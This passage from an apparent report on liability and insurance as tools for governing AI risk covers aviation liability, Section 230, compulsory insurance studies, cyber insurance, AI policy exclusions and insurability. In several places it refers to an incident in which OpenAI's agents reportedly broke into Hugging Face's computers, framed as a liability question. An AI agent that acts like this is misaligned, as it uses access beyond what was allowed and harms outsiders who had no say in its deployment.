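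Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ends a manufacturer's liability for accidents that happen more than 18 years after a plane's first delivery. The act covers planes with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled services. A new 18-year period starts for each replacement part. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, started again. American manufacturers delivered about 2,800 small aircraft in 2000, three times as many as in 1994 but less than a sixth of the 1978 figure.

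Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study accidents. A manufacturer can do little about a plane it designed two decades ago, so any change in safety when the manufacturer's liability ends should come from the people who own and fly the plane. From a sample of 20,000 aircraft, they estimated that losing the right to sue reduced a plane's annual chance of an accident by about 11%. Planes that turned 18 after the law was in force showed almost the same drop. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no effect. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the drop in the published version of the study as 13.6%.

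The explanation is moral hazard among pilots. Pilots have less reason to be careful if the manufacturer would compensate them or their families for part of the loss from a crash, and more reason if they would bear all of it themselves. After the law, owners retired more old planes, and pilots flew less at night and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok counted accidents per plane rather than per hour flown, so some of the improvement came from less flying. The law may also have saved fewer lives than the 11% suggests. The 2008 draft found a decline only in minor accidents, although the published version also found fewer major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

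The result depends on two unusual conditions. First, when the manufacturer's liability ended, it could no longer change how much care it had put into the plane, whereas a company designing a new plane could respond to the end of liability by spending less on safety. Second, the people who lost the right to sue were often the pilots. People on the ground can't file a flight plan or postpone a night flight, so taking away their right to sue wouldn't make anyone more careful.

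Congress seems to have distinguished people who chose to fly from people who did not. Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the Act, which suggests that their members would rather have new planes to buy than the right to sue over old ones. People on the ground had no such choice to make, and the Act does not apply to victims who were not aboard the aircraft. It also exempts patients on a medical flight, who had little choice about getting in. A manufacturer loses the Act's protection if it hid relevant information from the aviation regulator and that contributed to the harm.

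### Whether negligence law subsidised the railways

Historians have debated the same question about nineteenth-century industry. In *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977), Morton Horwitz of Harvard Law School claimed that American judges had once made people pay for the harm they caused more or less regardless of fault. In the nineteenth century, he argued, judges began to require proof of negligence and to limit damages, which left workers, farmers and neighbours to bear much of the harm done by railways, mills and factories. He saw this as a subsidy for economic growth that suited its beneficiaries because voters would notice it less than a tax.

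Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this claim by reading the nineteenth-century accident appeals of New Hampshire and California. He reported in a 1981 article that the older law had not clearly imposed strict liability, and that judges had demanded a high standard of care from railways and been fairly forgiving of careless victims. He found little sign that judges were trying to protect young industries. Injured workers were an exception, because courts often barred them from suing an employer over a fellow worker's mistake.

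Both sides can cite the law on railway fires. In 1866 New York's highest court ruled on a fire that a railway had carelessly started in its own woodshed and that had spread to a house 130 feet away. It held that the railway owed the homeowner nothing, partly because homeowners could buy their own insurance. This comes very close to the subsidy Horwitz described. But few other states adopted the rule, and in 1840 Massachusetts had already made railways strictly liable for fires their engines started, while allowing them to insure the property along their tracks. The state's railway network roughly tripled over the next ten years.

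Schwartz has the better evidence on what judges said and decided, at least in his two states. Appeals are weaker evidence about the many victims who settled for little money or never sued. Neither historian measured whether lower damages led railways to build more track. Governments also subsidised railways openly, and Congress alone gave them about 130 million acres of land, so the effect of accident law would be hard to isolate.

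### Section 230 and the internet industry

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, because Prodigy screened messages and so acted like a publisher. A service that screened nothing would have faced less risk of liability. Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and a site does not lose this protection by removing posts it finds objectionable.

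Section 230 made it much cheaper for websites to let strangers publish. If a site received a million posts a day and one in 100,000 led to a $50,000 claim, the claims would cost $500,000 a day, more than a young company selling a few advertisements could pay. It would have to check every post in advance or close. Under those conditions, review sites, forums and video services could hardly have grown as they did. Anupam Chander, a law professor, argued in 2014 that Section 230 and similar rules explain why most of the largest internet companies are American. The United States also had more venture capital and a very large market with one main language, so it is uncertain how much the law contributed.

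Weaker protection than Section 230 might have been enough for websites to grow. Section 230 protects a site from lawsuits over most harms caused by users' material, even if the site ignores warnings about it. But it does not cover copyright. Since 1998, a site that hosts users' material has had to remove infringing copies once it learns of them or risk losing its protection from copyright claims, and YouTube grew under that rule.

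Section 230 left some injured people with little chance of compensation. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats for weeks. An appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 barred his claim that the company had been too slow to remove the posts. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend later used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app's design was defective, but the courts dismissed his main claims, and he lost his appeal in 2019. Both men could still sue the person who had written the posts, but Zeran never found out who that was, and few individuals can pay large damages.

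Claims about design have since had more success. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by making their services addictive. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it from liability because she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge disagreed and upheld the $6 million award in June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

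*The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court let about 2,400 similar lawsuits continue without deciding whether Section 230 applies to them. Four states were also demanding $1.4 trillion from Meta, about 23 times its 2025 profit. A trial verdict under appeal doesn't bind other courts, so the Section 230 shield is narrower for now mainly in that companies must fight these cases and may lose them.

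Courts may find it hard to separate a platform's design from its content, because a feed that keeps someone scrolling does so with other people's posts. If they define design broadly, small forums could face the legal costs that Congress wanted to spare them in 1996. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but cautions those celebrating its defeat. Section 230 probably protects AI developers less than it protected social media companies, because it covers information that someone else provided and a chatbot writes its own answers.

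### Customers and outsiders

Market pressure protects customers better than it protects outsiders, as Trout also concludes, so the effect of limiting liability should depend on who loses the right to sue.

| Evidence | Who was harmed | What else encouraged care |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore on research spending | Mostly customers | Lost sales |
| Galasso and Luo on medical devices | Patients | Surgeons' choices and the device regulator |
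| Helland and Tabarrok on old aircraft | Mostly pilots and passengers | Pilots' own caution and the aviation regulator |
| Railway fires | Neighbours | Fire damage to the railway's own property |
| Zeran and Herrick | Outsiders | Bad publicity |
| The 2026 social media verdict | A user | Parents and advertisers, to some extent |

All the statistical evidence is wholly or mainly about customers. The evidence about outsiders comes from court cases and legal history, and none of the sources measured whether limiting outsiders' claims led to more innovation. The findings on implants and aircraft are therefore most relevant to an AI developer's dealings with its own users, such as a clinic that buys a diagnostic system and can check its answers. Hugging Face was an outsider, like the homeowner near the woodshed. It could have defended its computers better, but it had no say in whether or how OpenAI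 ran the test.

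## Whether compulsory insurance reduces harm

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect it to prevent accidents as well as compensate victims, because an insurer that must pay for a disaster has good reason to insist on precautions. But moral hazard may cancel or outweigh that gain. Economists have measured the net effect for oil wells, fuel tanks, cars, workplaces and Chinese factories, and their findings differ.

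### How much the insurer has to see

In the running example, the $20 billion company spends $139 million on care without insurance. Fully insured, it spends $300 million if the premium exactly reflects its care and nothing if the premium does not depend on it. Most real premiums lie in between. An insurer can count a company's safety staff, for example, but may not find out whether managers listen to them.

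Suppose the premium falls by $s million for every $1 million of expected harm the company prevents, with s between 0 and 1. Once the company has spent $x million on care, another $1 million prevents $20e^(−x/100) million of expected harm. The company therefore stops spending where s × 20e^(−x/100) = 1, or x = 100 × ln(20s).

| Premium saved per $1 million of expected harm prevented | Care ($ millions) | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($ millions) |
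|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 300 | 0.1% | 100 |
| $500,000 | 230 | 0.2% | 200 |
| $200,000 | 139 | 0.5% | 500 |
| $50,000 or less | 0 | 2% | 2,000 |

At $200,000, the company takes exactly as much care as it would without insurance, because the premium passes on a fifth of the harm, the same share that an uninsured company with $20 billion would bear. More generally, full insurance improves care only if s is greater than y/h, the share of the harm that the company could pay itself.

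When a potential accident would cause $100 billion in harm, compulsory insurance makes a company with $5 billion in assets more careful if the premium reflects more than a twentieth of its risk. For a company with $50 billion, the premium must reflect more than half. A company that could pay the full $100 billion becomes less careful unless the premium reflects its risk perfectly. Compulsory insurance is therefore most likely to prevent accidents among companies whose assets are small relative to the harm they could cause and whose precautions are easy to inspect.

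Insurance also changes which projects go ahead. When uninsured, the $20 billion company took on a harmful project that earned $300 million. With an accurate premium, care and insurance would cost it at least $400 million, so it would drop that project. A flat premium of $2 billion would also stop the harmful project, but it would stop another project that earned $1 billion and was well worth doing.

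### Oil wells and fuel tanks

Texas once had thousands of oil and gas companies with few assets to lose. A fifth of them took in less than $27,000 a year. Sealing one exhausted well to keep its contents out of groundwater typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). In 2001 the state passed a law that made every operator post a bond, an outside company's guarantee to pay if the operator does not. Companies selling these bonds considered an operator's finances and safety record when setting prices, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

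The requirement began in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare operators that already had bonds with similar ones that did not need them yet. Most of the figures below come from the paper's online appendix.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
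| Operators leaving the industry in a year | 9% | 15% |
| Among the smallest fifth | 17% | 28% |
| Among the largest fifth | 7% | 7% |
| Unsealed wells left behind each month | About 16 | About 3 |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | | Down 24% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | | Down 69% |

The evidence is strongest for the exits. They jumped in the year the requirement took effect, among the companies least able to pay, and Louisiana had no similar jump. Most of the small operators' production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so much of the improvement may have come from a change in who was drilling, and less from small operators becoming more careful.

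The falls in violations and blowouts are harder to interpret. Boomhower measured both from June 2001, nine months before the first operator needed a bond. Operators may have started taking more care early because a clean record would get them a cheaper bond. Violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, which fits that explanation. But the blowout records did not reliably identify the company, so nobody can tell whether small operators accounted for that drop. Comparing Texas with Louisiana also reduces the estimated fall in blowouts from 69% to 51%.

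Some of the companies that left may have been careful ones that could not find a bond. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to undo parts of the law said many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price. They were arguing on behalf of those producers, but insurers had become more cautious after September 2001.

As in coal mining, many required guarantees were too small. In 11 of the 13 states that *Managing Environmental Liability* covers, bonds fell short of the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. Large companies can also transfer their old wells to small ones. NBER reports that across four states, including Texas, owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have sealed a disused well five years after a transfer than if it had never changed hands. Small companies were the least likely to seal them.

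Michigan's petrol stations provide a closer test of pricing, because they had cover both before and after the policy changed. Federal rules from 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that provided this cover for a fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's age or condition. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

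Private insurers did charge more for riskier tanks. In 2004 one insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 extra but saved its owner over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states.

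| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference meant about 400 fewer leaks a year and saved roughly $400 million in clean-up costs over eight years, before subtracting what owners spent on better tanks. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, however, so its rate had more room to fall. If it would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's without private insurance, the insurance prevented about 250 leaks a year, not 400.

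Owners with private insurance also had some reason to hide leaks, since one insurer charged 10% to 20% more after a past leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because the fine for failing to report was $11,000 a day and an owner who removed a tank had to have the site checked. Stations closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so a wave of closures like the one in Texas cannot explain the difference. Michigan's leakiest stations may still have been more likely to close than Illinois's.

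The public funds had the power to punish careless owners but often did not use it. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that owners and state legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and that the polluted sites needed cleaning whoever was to blame. A private insurer could turn an owner away, and in 1997 one refused to cover unprotected steel tanks from 1975. A small station can escape fines by going bankrupt, as *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) points out, but it has to pay an insurance premium before the leak.

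### Cars and workplaces

For most of the history of car insurance, insurers knew a driver's age, vehicle and past claims but could not observe how fast the person drove. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied American states that made insurance compulsory at different times between 1970 and 1998. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that road deaths rose by about 2% for each point of that reduction. Drivers who bought insurance only because the law required it seem to have driven less carefully afterwards, or driven more.

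Multiplying the two figures suggests that a typical law raised deaths by nearly 5%. But Cohen and Dehejia found no clear change in deaths when they measured the laws' effect directly. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully. The 2% estimate was also no longer statistically significant when they used only the years close to each law, though this left them with a third of the data.

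*On the Road Again* gives some support to the moral hazard explanation. Between 1982 and 2006, when American states raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy, higher death rates tended to follow. But insurers can now monitor driving through a device in the car, and Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) found that drivers who agreed to this became about 30% safer while the device was recording. The problem with ordinary car insurance may therefore be that insurers see too little of how people drive.

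Insurance against injuries at work seems to have done better. Nearly every American state requires employers to carry workers' compensation, which pays injured workers whether or not anyone was at fault. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own accident record, while a small employer's is closer to its industry's average. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on deaths at work, and estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without the system.

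That figure requires some extrapolation. Every state already had workers' compensation, so the effect of removing it was estimated from how death rates varied with the benefits available to injured workers. The figure also probably doesn't hold for every workplace. Price Fishback (1987) found that deaths in American coal mines rose after states introduced workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. Miners worked largely unsupervised, so employers could do little to make them cut coal more carefully, no matter how much an accident raised the premium.

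### Pollution insurance in China

Chinese officials began encouraging polluting companies to buy liability insurance in 2007 and later made it compulsory for some. The policies started at different times in different places. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses these differences in timing and finds that companies put significantly less effort into treating their water pollution where the policies had started. The decline was smaller where environmental supervision was strict.

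Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied a rule in Shenzhen that required electroplating and circuit-board factories to buy pollution liability insurance. They compared these factories with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule, and found that environmental violations fell by 0.48 per factory a year, or 72%.

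Only about half the factories obeyed, though, and those that bought insurance committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that did not. The researchers suspect moral hazard, rather than a tendency for dirtier factories to insure. The uninsured factories had also become cleaner, perhaps because they expected to have to buy insurance eventually, at a price that would depend on their record. Or Shenzhen's inspectors may have been paying special attention to the same two industries in those years, in which case improvements they brought about would look like effects of the insurance rule in the comparison.

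The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, insurance seems to have made companies somewhat less careful. Shenzhen's factories improved anyway, according to the researchers, because the prospect of a premium based on past violations had a stronger effect. The studies also measure different things, since a factory can treat its waste water less thoroughly and still stay within the legal limits.

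### Boilers, crash tests and the insurer's tools

Trout notes that, by some estimates, liability insurers pay 90% of the money injured people receive through tort claims. Besides inspecting, varying the premium and making the customer pay part of each loss, insurers can coach customers on safety and refuse to cover anyone who does not take particular precautions. They can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

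A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of any loss, which gives it a reason to take care even if the insurer can't observe how careful it is. With a flat premium and a $10 billion deductible, the company in the running example would spend $69 million on care, and its chance of an accident would be 1% instead of 2%. If the premium also reflected a fifth of the risk that the insurer carried, the company would spend $172 million and the chance would fall to about 0.36%. Together, the deductible and the risk-based premium would bring the chance below the 0.5% expected without insurance, which neither would do alone. The company must be able to pay the deductible, or the judgment-proof problem returns.

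Insurers can also refuse a claim when the customer has broken the terms of the policy. This is a strong threat to a company that wants its own factory rebuilt. When the claim is for harm to someone else, refusal hurts the victim, and a company with few assets may not care much. A compulsory insurance law can require the insurer to pay the victim first and then seek repayment from the customer, but the insurer will recover little if the customer is bankrupt.

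Insurers tried to prevent steam boiler explosions, which were common in nineteenth-century factories and steamboats, mainly by inspecting the boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered and spent a large part of its premium income on these inspections. Its engineers learned why boilers failed and later helped write national design standards, which many states turned into law. Explosions became far less common, though better steel and the state laws also contributed.

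Factory owners mostly bought boiler insurance by choice, because an explosion would wreck their own building. Trout distinguishes such cases from regulation by insurance. In these cases, the owner already wants a safe boiler and hires an insurer that can inspect it better than the owner could. Neighbors benefit too, but the example is weak evidence that an insurer can make a company protect strangers when the company doesn't want to.

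Insurers can reduce harm by funding research, as car crash tests show. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new models and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, and just three of the first eleven luxury models did well. Manufacturers then strengthened their designs. A single driver would never pay for such a test, and hundreds of millions of drivers could hardly organise one, but a few large insurers can share the cost and save money on claims.

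The ratings influence manufacturers because customers prefer cars that will protect them. For decades they measured mainly the safety of people inside the car. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by about 80% between 2009 and 2022, but the institute didn't begin rating systems that brake for pedestrians until 2019. Insurers also pay for some pedestrian injuries, so they had a financial reason to act sooner. But car buyers benefit much less from a better pedestrian rating than from a better crash rating, so pedestrian ratings influence manufacturers less.

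### Cyber insurance and the ransom problem

Cyber insurance covers a company's costs after a hacking attack, often including any ransom. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff treat its record as a warning. They argue that insurers did little to improve security despite having a financial interest in it.

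This was partly because insurers checked so little. Many relied on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers said it learned only after hackers had broken in that the company used it just for its firewall.

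Insurers found it hard to keep up stricter checks because they competed on price, and a customer who disliked one insurer's demands could find another that asked for less. After a wave of ransom attacks, American cyber insurance prices rose by 130% in the year to late 2021, according to the broker Marsh, and insurers began turning away companies without multi-factor authentication or protected backups. By 2023 prices were falling again and customers had more choice. Insurers could evidently raise standards when cover was scarce, but they did so only after losing a lot of money.

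Insurers can also have a financial incentive to pay ransoms that encourage more attacks. Suppose a company's files can be unlocked for a $1 million ransom or rebuilt for $3 million, and each ransom encourages new attacks that cost other companies $4 million. An insurer with 5% of the market expects to cover only $200,000 of those losses, so paying the ransom costs it $1.2 million in total, which is less than the cost of rebuilding. An insurer that covered every company would face a total of $5 million and would choose to rebuild.

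Insurers also make it harder to learn from cyberattacks. They often arrange for a lawyer to run the investigation, so that people suing the company cannot obtain the findings. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that these lawyers discourage investigators from writing detailed reports. This saves the insurer money on the lawsuit but deprives it of information about which precautions work.

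The evidence against cyber insurance comes largely from interviews, contracts and market prices. It does not include a comparison of attack rates like the one between Michigan and Illinois, so companies might have been even less secure without insurance. Trout accepts that insurers have undercut one another and encouraged box-ticking, but he regards this as a fault of particular markets that a well-designed law could avoid. For the largest AI risks, he favours a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. It would have no rivals to undercut it, and in the ransom example it would refuse to pay. But a badly run monopoly could overcharge its customers or inspect them carelessly without losing any.

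### Trout's two-step test

Trout draws on this mixed record to propose a test of when insurance will reduce harm. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain if AI insurance were compulsory, though he states that it did not fund the research, which two nonprofits supported. His test is qualitative, and he does not estimate the size of the effects.

**What could insurance correct?** If companies already take the right amount of care, an insurer can only make things worse. So the first step is to look for reasons why they take too little. Limited assets are the best-known reason, and the hope of a government rescue has much the same effect. Others have nothing to do with bankruptcy:

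- Managers may be overconfident, or may expect to leave before anything goes wrong. A premium turns a disaster that they can ignore into a bill that arrives every year.
- One company's accident can damage the reputation of the whole industry, but that company bears only part of the damage.
- Competitors may copy safety research without paying for it. If a $50 million project would save each of five companies $20 million, none of them will fund it alone, but an insurer of all five would save $100 million.

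Trout sees the most for insurers to correct in rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, whom market pressure protects least.

The second step is to ask whether the insurer would do enough to overcome moral hazard. That depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. The insurer is more likely to do enough if losses are frequent and predictable, if it can keep up with changes in the danger, if it specialises in the risk, and if it does not have to compete by asking fewer questions.

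Both steps work well for Michigan's fuel tanks. Many stations were too small to pay for a serious leak, and an insurer could learn most of what it needed from a tank's age and material. The second step works badly for cyber insurance, because hackers change their methods to get around whatever defences insurers ask for.

Insurance has the most to correct in rare disasters, the accidents that interest Trout most, but insurers also have the least experience with them. In the early 1990s Michigan's tanks leaked about 1,600 times a year, so insurers could soon tell which kinds were dangerous. An insurer covering five AI companies, each with a 0.5% annual chance of causing a disaster, would wait 40 years on average for its first claim. It would have to base its premiums on inspections and models of what might go wrong, and it could charge careful and careless companies the wrong prices for decades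 without finding out.

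## Whether insurers can cover frontier AI

An insurer can also refuse to sell a policy if it expects the first claim to take 40 years to arrive. In 2026, dozens of American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from policies for ordinary businesses, while a few specialist insurers sold small amounts of cover explicitly for AI.

### AI exclusions and specialist policies

Most business policies do not mention AI. If a firm's chatbot gives advice that injures somebody, the firm's liability insurer may have to pay, even though it did not consider that risk when it set the premium. Insurers call this "silent AI". Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure comes from policies that do not mention AI. It also cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, in which one in five insurance professionals said their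 clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

Many American insurers use standard policy wording drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a private company. Its exclusion for generative AI took effect for general liability policies on 1 January 2026. Insurers usually have to file such changes with state regulators. More than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In April The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

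These figures count permissions to exclude AI, which insurers need not use. AIG secured the option but has no current plans to use it. Some exclusions would remove a great deal of cover, however. W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI played a part. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's normal payout limit.

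On 10 July 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even without an exclusion, a policy may not cover what an agent does. Coverage under some cyber policies depends on what a "user" did, and if the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer can argue that a rogue agent is neither.

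CSIS illustrates insurers' retreat from AI with a table of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight kinds of corporate policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That count makes cover look scarcer than it is, because it includes combinations no one would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. In the same table, product and general liability policies cover injuries and property damage, the losses an outsider is most likely to suffer in an ordinary accident. The table also predates the new exclusions, since the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's research body, had adapted it from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon.

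The specialists sell several kinds of policy. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. Armilla covers a system's errors and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. AXA XL adds AI cover to its cyber policies for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. These amounts would suit a software firm or a hospital, but $50 million is only 0.05% of the damage from the $100 billion accident in the running example.

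### What developers hold

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. That is three times what Delangue asked for after the break-in and 1.5% of a $20 billion judgment. Nobody outside the two companies and their insurers knows whether the policy would have applied to the break-in. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models.

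Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had copied. It is paying from its own funds, and the settlement is five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Anthropic could therefore afford to pay for large-scale harm to outsiders, as the authors had no contract with the company. It has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

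Developers also hold ordinary business policies. Trout expects these to cover many small accidents, such as an agent that writes faulty code. But the policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a developer whose agent shut down a power grid might collect nothing. The policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If that limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them combined.

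OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If a developer puts $1 billion into one, the group has no more money than before. The money may be safer for victims, because suppliers and lenders would find it harder to claim it if the developer failed. A captive can also buy reinsurance from outside companies. But its managers work for the company whose risks they are supposed to judge, and Trout therefore expects captives to do little to make developers more careful.

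### Why a contract cannot cap an outsider's claim

OpenAI's standard business terms also cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers use similar terms. Several developers make an exception for copyright, promising to protect customers from claims. Even large companies tend to accept these terms, because only a few developers sell the best models.

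Suppose a clinic pays a developer $40,000 a year for a model that helps with diagnosis, and a wrong answer does a patient $5 million of harm. The patient sues the clinic and wins. Under the developer's terms, the clinic can recover at most $40,000 from the developer, so the clinic or its insurer bears the other $4.96 million. But those terms don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them. If the patient sues the developer and proves the case, the developer owes the full $5 million.

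The clause therefore divides the loss between the developer and its customer. It can still hurt the patient indirectly if the clinic cannot pay and a court finds that the developer was not at fault. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time of the break-in. CSIS treats this as a weakness because Hugging Face had no agreed terms to rely on, but the lack of a contract also means no clause limits what it could claim.

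### The Berliner test

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to the risks businesses face from generative AI.

| Criterion | What makes a risk insurable | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without proper checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
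| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it | One fault can disrupt a whole industry |
| Average loss | Moderate | Fines and damages can be very large |
| Frequency | Enough claims to learn from | Little data so far, though claims should become frequent enough |
| Information | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify safeguards |
| Premiums | High enough to cover losses, low enough to afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
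| Cover limits | High enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer much |
| Public policy | Society accepts the insurance | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legality | The law is clear and allows it | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a summary of the full report, highlights three criteria for insurability that generative AI risks fail: maximum possible loss, average loss and information. The full report rates all three as violations of insurability under traditional insurance models, but calls its ratings inherently subjective.

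When the maximum possible loss is too large to insure in full, an insurer can limit how much the policy pays. American nuclear insurers did this in the 1950s, when they covered less than 1% of the feared loss. An AI developer may therefore still get some insurance, but most of the loss from a disaster would probably be uninsured.

The average loss from AI is hard to estimate. A tribunal made Air Canada pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misled a passenger, while Anthropic's settlement cost about two and a half million times as much. Car accidents also vary widely, from scratched bumpers to lifelong paralysis, but insurers cover them without much trouble because they have millions of past claims to average. For AI they have only a few hundred cases, of very different kinds.

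Information is the hardest of the three. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market about AI and found that their answers mostly rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often do not ask whether a customer uses AI. They know even less about the most powerful models, which developers sometimes release only to approved users. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

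Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. An insurer can fairly cheaply hire experts to attack an AI system and look for weaknesses, whereas nobody could melt down a nuclear reactor as a test. The insurer could make such tests a condition of cover.

The Geneva ratings concern thousands of businesses that use AI. A frontier developer could cause a much worse accident than those businesses could, but an insurer with five very large customers can afford to place engineers at each one, which it could never do for 10,000 clinics and shops. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

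### Why 10,000 customers can be a single risk

Insurance works because customers mostly do not suffer losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million, so it needs to collect $10,000 a year from each customer.

If the businesses suffer losses independently, for instance because each makes its own mistakes in using the model, the number of claims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), which is about 10. The insurer pays between $80 million and $120 million in roughly 19 years out of 20. The chance of paying more than $150 million is about one in a million.

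Now suppose all the losses come from one fault in the model, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any year and hits every customer at once. On average, the insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a normal year | $80 million to $120 million | Nothing |
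| Money needed for a bad year | $150 million | $10 billion |
| Premium if investors charge 3% a year for the extra money | About $10,150 | About $39,700 |

The average loss is the same, but the shared fault makes the premium almost four times as high because somebody has to keep $9.9 billion available. Adding customers makes the problem worse, since growing from 10,000 customers to 40,000 raises the insurer's possible loss from $10 billion to $40 billion. If losses were independent, the same growth would halve the insurer's uncertainty relative to its average claims.

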